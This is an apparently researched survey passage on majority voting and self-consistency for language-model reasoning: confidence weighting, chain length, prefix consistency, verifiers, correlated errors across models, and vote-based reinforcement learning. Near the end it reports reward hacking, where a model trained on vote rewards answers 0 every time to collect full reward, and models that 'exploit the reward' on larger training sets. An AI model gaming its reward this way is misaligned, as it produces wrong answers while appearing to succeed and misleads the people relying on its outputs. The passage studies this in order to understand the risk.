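If three voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the most reliable voter outweighs the other two together. When that voter chooses A and the others choose B, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in favor of A, so A is right 80% of the time, but an equal vote would return B. Over all questions, the equal vote is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. Six 60% voters would have to agree to overrule the 90% voter.

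With two possible answers, a voter that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer. With k possible answers and evenly spread errors, a voter that is right with probability p gets a weight of log((k − 1)p/(1 − p)). A voter that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions therefore still gets a positive weight.

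Samples from one prompt all have the same p on a given question unless something in the chains distinguishes them. A useful signal must therefore separate right from wrong chains for the same question. A score that is only lower on hard questions can't help, because it lowers the weight of every candidate answer together. For this reason, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, test signals within each question. They measure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right chain scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal.

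The weights also have to differ enough to change which answer wins. If 300 chains give one answer and 200 give another, the minority answer wins only if its chains' average weight is more than 1.5 times that of the majority's chains. A score that varies by a few percent between chains will almost never change the result.

### Token confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, score a chain by how sure the model was of each next token. At each position, they take the k most probable tokens and compute

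confidence = −(1/k) × Σⱼ log P(token j)

Confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very negative log probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

Averaging confidence over the whole chain can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore also score a chain by its lowest average over any window of 2,048 tokens, or by the average over its last 2,048 tokens. They weight each chain's vote in proportion to its score, and can also discard the chains with lower confidence before the vote.

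The experiments covered five open reasoning models on four mathematics competitions and, for three of the models, on GPQA Diamond. Every rule in the table starts from the same 512 chains per question, so generation takes the same amount of compute for each rule.

| Source of the weights (average accuracy in %) | All chains vote | Most confident 90% vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
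| None (equal votes) | 83.0 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Whole chain | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Lowest window | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| First tenth of the chain | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

Weighting alone added at most 0.2 points. Nearly all of the gain came from discarding 90% of the chains, which amounts to a much steeper weighting. Confidence at the start of a chain did not help, probably because the model is still restating the problem and planning there.

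Discarding so many chains can raise or lower accuracy. Scoring chains on their last 2,048 tokens raised DeepSeek-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, from 69.6% to 83.9% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament. On the same test, it lowered OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues trace such losses to questions where the most confident chains share a wrong answer. Their best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for the plain vote, a difference of less than one question in 30.

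Token confidence measures how predictable the text was to the model, not whether the answer is right. A model that misreads a problem and then does routine arithmetic may be confident throughout. Iwase and colleagues found that on Ministral3-14B, a reasoning model from Mistral, confidence at the end of the chain had an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.42, meaning that wrong chains tended to be more confident than correct ones.

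Other tests also found little benefit from weights alone. Althoubi weighted the eight-sample votes described earlier using six signals and a trained combination of them. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant gain over the plain vote, and weighting left 98.5% of the results unchanged. The average gain was 0.6 points on 90 AIME problems and 0.15 on MATH-500, so weighting may help slightly, but too little to justify much effort. Althoubi did not test discarding chains, but *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did, with 128 chains per question. It reports that rules of this kind barely changed the plain vote's accuracy unless they kept only the top 10%, or about 13 chains.

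The method can also save tokens. In this version, the program completes 16 chains, uses them to set a confidence threshold and abandons any later chain whose confidence falls below it. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning chains early reduced token use by 30%, and adding the stopping rule increased the total reduction to 67%. For DeepSeek-8B, the figures were 57% and 78%. The plain vote in this comparison always used all 512 chains, although it could have stopped early too, so only the savings from abandoned chains can clearly be attributed to the confidence score.

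### The probability of whole chains

*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* proposes a different use of the model's probabilities. With n samples, an answer's share of the votes estimates its probability p with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, so doubling the samples only halves the error. But the model also provides the exact probability of every chain it samples. The proposed method, perplexity consistency, adds these up:

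score(a) = Σ P(r | x), over the distinct sampled chains r that end at a

In the earlier bicycle example, four chains with probability 0.15 each led to the answer 25. Once all four have been sampled, the score for 25 is exactly 0.60, and further samples don't change it. If k equally likely chains with total probability p lead to an answer, the chance that a particular one is still missing after n samples is (1 − p/k)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

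This advantage depends on k being small. If 1,000 chains equally share a total probability of 0.5, then 64 samples can cover at most 0.032 of that 0.5. Long chains hardly ever repeat, so in practice this rule is almost the same as the raw weighting that did badly in 2022.

According to the theory, the exponential rate no longer holds when the probabilities are very small. The full method therefore adds a pruning step, which sorts each question's chains into high-probability and low-probability groups and discards most of the low-probability ones. With InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, a small mathematics model, average accuracy on four tests rose from 24.8% for the plain vote to 26.1% with the same number of samples. Most of that gain came from one test, where accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.6%. With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the gains were between 0.0 and 0.6 points.

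The savings in samples were larger, at least for InternLM, where the full method matched the plain vote's best accuracy with 32 to 64 samples instead of 64 to 128. This fits the theory, because adding up probabilities estimates the same quantity as the vote but needs fewer samples. If the model's most common answer is wrong, perplexity consistency will also converge on it. Pruning might prevent this by removing improbable wrong chains, but it can also remove a correct solution to which the model assigns a low probability.

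### The length of the chain

Reasoning models tend to write longer chains of thought when they get a question wrong. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared right and wrong chains for the same questions and found that the right ones were shorter on average for every model and test. Longer chains contained more points where the model reconsidered its reasoning, often beginning with "Wait". When the researchers prompted models to keep revising, fewer than 10% of answers changed from wrong to right.

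Their method, Shortest Majority Vote, groups the samples by answer. If an answer has c votes and its chains have an average length of l tokens, then

score = c / log l

Because of the logarithm, length has only a small effect on the score. An average length of 5,000 tokens instead of 10,000 increases the score by 8%. In a vote of eight to seven, if the seven chains averaged 5,000 tokens, the eight would have to average nearly 17,000 for the result to change. The rule therefore mostly breaks ties, which matters most when there are only two samples.

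The table gives results on 90 AIME problems. QwQ and LIMO are open reasoning models.

| Model (accuracy in %) | Two samples, plain vote | Two samples, with length | 16 samples, plain vote | 16 samples, with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.8 | 62.2 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.9 | 60.4 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.0 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| LIMO | 56.7 | 60.9 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
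| QwQ | 41.8 | 40.2 | 51.3 | 50.9 |

The average gain was two points with two samples and 0.7 points with 16. On GPQA Diamond with 16 samples, it was 0.3 points. The method saves no tokens, since it needs every chain to finish, but counting them takes almost no computation. For the 32-billion-parameter model, returning the answer from the shortest of 16 chains gave 62.0% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for voting.

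A short chain can also mean that the model overlooked a difficulty. Zeng and colleagues suggest favouring longer chains for models that make good use of extra reasoning, so users would need labelled questions to know whether to favour short or long chains. Althoubi found that length predicted correctness well on mathematics but much less well on multiple-choice tests, and attributes the mathematics result to hard problems needing longer chains. That part of the signal distinguishes hard questions from easy ones, so it doesn't help in a vote among chains that answer the same question.

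### Cutting a chain and finishing it again

To test each chain, Iwase and colleagues cut it after 75% of its tokens, have the model write the ending again and compare the two final answers. If the answers match, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each gets a smaller vote, an eighth under the steepest of the three weightings they test. Because the second answer also counts, a correct answer can enter the vote even if none of the original chains reached it.

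The method works if right answers survive more often than wrong ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model's first answer is right with probability π, and right and wrong answers survive with probabilities r and w. Pairs that disagree give equal votes to both answers and cancel out. The right answer then wins a large vote if πr > (1 − π)w, or

π > w / (r + w)

On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its right answers 66% of the time and its wrong ones 22%. At those rates, the right answer would win whenever π is above 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. But these rates are averages over all the questions, and Iwase and colleagues found that the model repeated right answers less often on harder ones, so the threshold for a hard question is probably higher.

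Right answers survived more often for all five models on all four benchmarks, and this signal had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the model's preference for its final answer token, by contrast, did not help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. One explanation the paper offers is that the useful variation is in the reasoning chain, and the answer is already settled by the time the model writes it.

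Counting the tokens it regenerates, prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than a plain vote, and up to 21 times fewer, to reach 99% of the improvement that a plain vote eventually makes over a single chain. The saving depends on the target. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a plain vote raises GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 33.8% to 50.0%, and needed about 107,000 tokens for 90% of that gain and 2.5 million for 99%. Prefix consistency used about half as many tokens to reach 90% and about a twentieth as many to reach 99%.

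Accuracy improved on some tests as well. With a budget of five million tokens, Ministral3-14B reached 61.6% on AIME 2025, while the plain vote levels off at 57.6%. GPT-OSS-120B reached only 50.3% on FrontierScience-Olympiad, so almost all of the benefit there was a saving in tokens. With Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, a single chain was already right 90% of the time, and the method used more tokens than a plain vote. Adaptive-Consistency, the stopping rule, used far fewer tokens in that case.

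The second ending builds on any mistake in the first three quarters of the chain, so the model can repeat a wrong answer too. GPT-OSS-120B repeated 62% of its wrong answers on AIME 2025. A smaller NVIDIA model, Nemotron2-9B, repeated 45% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones on the science questions, so repetition was only weak evidence that an answer was right. The method doesn't need token probabilities, but the model must be able to continue a partial chain, which rules out services that hide the reasoning.

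### Verifiers

Weighting samples by the model's own signals often fails to select a correct answer even when one was sampled. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fine-tuned a model to state its confidence and used that confidence to weight 16 samples per question on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. The weighted vote was right on 79.1% of questions and the plain vote on 78.6%, although at least one sample was right on 87.2%.

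A trained verifier is a separate model that learns to score solutions from examples marked right or wrong, so it adds information that the samples do not contain. Cobbe and colleagues trained one for mathematics in 2021, and Lightman and colleagues later trained verifiers to score each step of a solution. For some tasks, a program can check solutions instead, for instance by running code on test cases.

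An answer with only one vote can still win if a verifier scores the samples. Suppose one sample is right and scores 0.9, while seven share a wrong answer and score 0.2 each. Choosing the highest-scoring sample returns the right answer, but adding up the scores for each answer returns the wrong one, by 1.4 to 0.9. If the seven scored 0.1 each, both rules would return the right answer.

Choosing the sample with the highest score is risky because each extra sample is another chance for the verifier to overrate a wrong solution. If 1% of wrong solutions receive a very high score, 100 independent wrong solutions have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Adding up the scores for each answer reduces this risk, since one overrated sample then has to outweigh many others.

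*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled data to train a small ranking model on five features of each candidate answer, including its length, its share of the votes and how similar the reasoning chains behind it are. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 3.6% to 8.0% higher in relative terms (roughly two to three percentage points) than with a plain vote over the same number of samples.

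The evidence for this method is promising but not yet solid. The reported scores have no error bars, and the ranker learned from labelled questions, while the plain vote used no labels. The two question-answering tests counted an answer as right if it contained the reference text. This could favour longer answers, and length is one of the ranker's features. The method also transferred poorly to mathematics. Rankers that Marina and colleagues trained on the question-answering sets averaged 50% and 52% on MATH-500, against 60% for one trained on mathematics, so a system that handles several kinds of question may need labels for each.

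## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

With enough samples, an equal vote settles on the model's most common answer, even if it's wrong. Verifiers and rankers can select a right answer that only a few samples reached, but they usually need labelled data. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measure how much equal voting reduces accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. They also describe a separate limit, on how precisely repeated samples can measure a model's average accuracy.

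### Right answers that lose the vote

When a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, raising the number of samples from five to 41 lowers the chance that the vote is right from 32% to about 10%, as in the earlier table for Condorcet's theorem. It also raises the chance that at least one sample is right from 92% to almost 100%.

Over a whole benchmark, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. Coverage approaches a higher limit, the share of questions that the model ever gets right. Bay and Yearick compared the two using samples that other researchers had released.

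| Test and model (accuracy in %) | Samples per question | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 |

On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy hardly improved after about 64 samples. For 43% of the questions, at least one of the 256 samples was right but the vote was wrong. More sampling hurts on some questions, but average accuracy on this test levelled off instead of falling.

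Voting was much more accurate because the wrong answers were scattered. The right answer appeared in more than half of the samples on only 20% of the questions, yet the vote was right on 45%. On the additional 25%, the right answer won with less than half the votes.

High coverage doesn't always mean that a model can solve the problem. In 10,000 attempts, some faulty solutions may reach the right number by luck. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Coverage is also of little use without a verifier.

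To decide when to stop sampling, Bay and Yearick propose the effective number of answers:

1 / Σₐ P(a | question)²

Five equally likely answers give an effective number of 5, and a few common answers with many rare ones give a value close to the number of common ones. The median on MATH-500 was about 13. The suggested rule is that a vote needs roughly as many samples as the effective number, or a small multiple of it. But the rule fails for near-ties. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number is 2, but by the margin formula the vote needs thousands of samples to find the leader reliably.

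They also recommend making the answers more varied, for example with a higher temperature or different prompts, and predict that this will raise the limit, but they have not tested the prediction. Variety can raise the limit only if it makes the right answer the most common one on more questions. A change of wording might do this by removing a bias.

### What repeated samples reveal about average accuracy

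The second limit concerns measurement. Researchers often sample several answers per benchmark question and report the average accuracy. Write s for the average accuracy and r for the correlation between the correctness of two samples from the same question. The variance of the number of right answers among n samples is

n × s(1 − s) + n(n − 1) × r × s(1 − s)

The first term is the variance for independent samples, and the second adds the covariance of every pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right answers, which equals the variance for a smaller number of independent samples:

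effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.1, 40 samples are worth about 8 independent ones and 1,000 are worth 9.9. The limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation, so here it is 10. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people in one household, who tend to give similar answers.

A model's samples can be independent on each question and still be correlated across a benchmark. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. On any given question, a right first answer does not change the chance that the second is right. But if the question is drawn at random, a right first answer makes it more likely that the question is an easy one, which raises the chance that the second answer is right from 50% to 82%. The correlation is the variance of the questions' success rates divided by s(1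 − s), where s is the average success rate, or 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

Bay and Yearick estimated correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 across questions for the two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH. At these values, 10,000 samples of a question are equivalent to only about two independent ones. To check for dependence within a question, they compared five runs of Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 and found a correlation of about 0.0007. Running the model again therefore hardly changed its success rate on a given question, and nearly all the correlation came from differences in difficulty between questions.

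This matters if the benchmark questions represent a wider population. In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, 100 questions with one sample each give a standard error of 5 points. Taking 40 samples of each question reduces it only to 4 points, while using 200 questions with one sample each reduces it to 3.5. If the goal is only to measure the model's accuracy on those particular 100 questions, differences in their difficulty add no random error, and taking 40 samples per question reduces the standard error from 3 points to 0.5.

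The effective sample size doesn't determine how accurate a vote can be. In the same example, the vote is right on the easy half of the questions. On the hard half, the right answer has a probability of only 10%, but it still wins if the wrong answers vary enough that each has a probability below 10%, and loses if the wrong answers are all the same. The limit on the vote's accuracy can therefore be anywhere between 50% and 100%, although the correlation is 0.64 in every case.

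### Agreement as a sign of correctness

The self-consistency paper of 2022 found that accuracy tended to be higher when more samples agreed. Many systems now use agreement to decide which answers to trust. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this use with 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course each ran assigned questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.

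Agreement predicted whether the vote was right, but only weakly. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that greater agreement always went with correctness. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond. The first two rows cover one set of questions and the last two another.

| Model and prompt (in %) | Vote accuracy | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
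|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning chain requested | 48 | 77 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no reasoning chain requested | 52 | 62 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no reasoning chain requested | 52 | 59 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning chain | 58 | 59 | 28 |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed most often, but 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 28% for the mini model with reasoning chains. Part of this gap comes from the prompt, since adding reasoning chains alone lowered the mini model's error rate from 39% to 28%. Ding did not test GPT-4.1 with a prompt that asked for reasoning chains, so its result is weak evidence of how self-consistency performs in its usual form.

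The results still fit the 2022 finding. By the table's figures, GPT-4.1's vote was right about 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed and about 35% of the time otherwise. For the mini model with reasoning chains, the figures were 72% and 38%, a wider gap. Votes with high agreement were therefore more likely to be right in both cases, but 80% agreement did not mean an 80% chance of being right.

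The type of question also matters. For every model and prompt, agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong ones can scatter. On GPQA Diamond's four-option questions, even two random guesses agree about a quarter of the time.

Many of the confident errors recurred even though each student had written a different prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement among the samples but no more than 30% correct answers. Ding acknowledges that the answer key may be wrong for some of these questions.

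Ding tested whether the models were agreeing on an option's position instead of its content by running 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The same option won under all three orders for only 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with the mini model. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. Shuffling the options for each run, as Medprompt does, would therefore turn some of the agreement into visible disagreement.

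Accuracy fell after the shuffling too, from 50% to 29% for the mini model and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A preference for certain positions should not by itself lower accuracy, because each letter was the right answer equally often in the original order. With only 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain much of the fall.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored answers, a stopping rule used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model, GPT-4.1, worked less well. This reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% when the mini model answered everything, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the mini model on these questions.

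GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main audit did not include models trained to reason at length. A small follow-up on three newer Claude models, with ten samples per question, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions, so high agreement was a much more reliable sign of a correct answer for Sonnet 4.6 than for Opus 4.7.

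### Whether different models make different mistakes

A different model may not share the first model's errors, so voting across models could succeed where resampling fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a large test of this idea, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option legal questions to 15 models from about a dozen developers and took a majority vote.

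The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat high if it includes questions on which only one model failed, since a single model always agrees with itself. Some errors had an obvious common cause, such as a document missing from the prompt or a ruling issued after the models were trained.

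The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Voting makes sense when one doesn't know which model is best. Once a labelled test has identified a clear leader, that model alone is more accurate and costs much less to run.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This coverage figure is very weak evidence of how much the models know between them, because 15 independent random guessers would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

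*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows how much the question format affects whether models all fail together. On 79 GPQA Diamond questions, the models almost never all missed the same question when they could see the answer options. When Chen removed the options and asked for a free answer, every model missed the same ten questions.

The main study covered 67 models from 21 developers, and all of them were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500 (5.2%). A vote can return only an answer that some model gave, so no vote over these models could score above 94.8%. The same limit applies to a router, a program that picks one model for each question.

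These figures are probably too pessimistic. The best single model scored only 83.6% in Chen's test, while Loo measured 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, and Althoubi's much smaller reasoning models averaged about 96%. Chen's program graded answers by mechanical matching, and an earlier correction to it changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 points, so some of the 17 shared failures may be correct answers that the program failed to match.

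Chen's point about correlation does not depend on the scoring. Researchers often measure how similar models are by correlating the errors of each pair, but these correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In one case, either no models or exactly two fail on each question, and the four possible outcomes (no failure or any of the three pairs) are equally likely. In another, either exactly one model or all three fail on each question, again with four equally likely outcomes. Any two models fail together a quarter of the time in both cases, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three never fail together in the first case, while they fail together a quarter of the time in the second.

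Chen also tried all 455 combinations of three models from a pool of 15. On a hard multiple-choice test, the vote scored on average ten points lower than the best of its three models, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, a vote over three different models beat a vote over three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a program is correct. It assumes that each judgment depends on a hidden score and estimates the correlation between two judges' hidden scores. This correlation is different from the r in the effective sample size formula, so it can't be used there. Across 28 models, the median correlation between repeated runs of one model was 1.00, and a vote over three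 runs gained almost nothing. Between models from different families, it was about 0.6.

Under their simplest model, if each judge is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote over an unlimited number of judges is

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With judges who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for one judge. Different models therefore remove some of the error that resampling leaves, but less than a third of it in this example.

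Choosing models from different families may achieve even less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Lower correlation reduces only the second term. One comparison used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly.

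Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, each must be wrong at least once. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of claims to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The check misses errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it does not show that the models are right.

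### Votes as training rewards

A vote can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. For each question, the program samples 64 answers and takes the majority answer as a provisional label. A sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 otherwise. The program then updates the model and repeats the process, so the labels change as the model does.

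| Model (single-sample accuracy in %, before → after) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on mathematics were large, and a model trained on one test also improved on the others. Part of the improvement may come from better formatting or shorter answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, below its 36.3% on problems of medium difficulty. Training on the easiest problems raised accuracy on them to 71.2% and shortened the average answer from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may have been able to solve many of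 these problems but failed to finish in the required form.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that this kind of reward, combined with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, shifts probability towards the most common answer. Suppose that answer has probability 0.4 and training triples its weight relative to all the others. After rescaling, its probability is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. A vote then needs fewer samples to settle on that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

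On a set of US school competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its vote before training. If training on each question affected only the answers to that question, a single sample could at best have become as accurate as the original vote.

One explanation from Zuo and colleagues is that rewards can be right even when labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right label for 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true labels would have given. If the right answer is 42 and the vote gives 17, a sample with the answer 23 still gets zero reward, as it should. The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if every sample got zero reward, about 87% of the rewards would be correct for a model that is right 12.9% of the time. Whenever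 the label is wrong, every positive reward also goes to a wrong answer.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation, which is that the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they all push the model the same way. Each training step combines the effects of many questions, and a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A hundred pushes of size 1 add up to 100 if they share a direction, but only to about 10 if their directions are random.

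They found that errors from wrong votes pointed in nearly random directions, while the effects of true labels partly lined up. In a control experiment, they reversed true rewards at random with probability ε, which on average gives

expected update = (1 − 2ε) × update with true rewards

When 30% of the rewards are reversed at random, the update shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction. Reversing about the same share according to answer length turned the update more than 90 degrees away from the one with true rewards. Shared errors therefore do far more damage than random ones, as they do in a vote.

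Training also improved answers to questions outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on votes on other problems, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

Still, most of the gain came from making single answers more consistent. Over all of MATH-500, training on votes raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on true labels. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true labels. Wilson and colleagues ran full training only on this Qwen model and caution that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

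Training on votes can also reinforce a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer that wins the vote becomes more likely through training and wins by more the next time, while right answers receive no reward and become rarer. Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the risk is greatest where users most need help. The paper's remedy is to check solutions with an external tool and give verified ones more weight in the vote.

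A model can even maximise the reward while giving wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. In two very different problems, the reasoning reached the correct result, 68.4 grams in one case, but the final answer was 0. All the samples earned the full reward because they gave the same answer.

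Such failures often follow a period of real improvement. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites research in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led models to exploit the reward. This is a reason not to rely too much on the averaging effect that Wilson and colleagues describe. Adding questions cancels errors that point in different directions, but it also gives the model more chances to be rewarded for a shared shortcut, such as always answering 0.

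Drawing more samples per question cannot remove the risk that the most common answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make smaller updates on questions where the vote is unreliable, which reduces the effect of having too few samples. But they note that the bias from a wrong most common answer generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.
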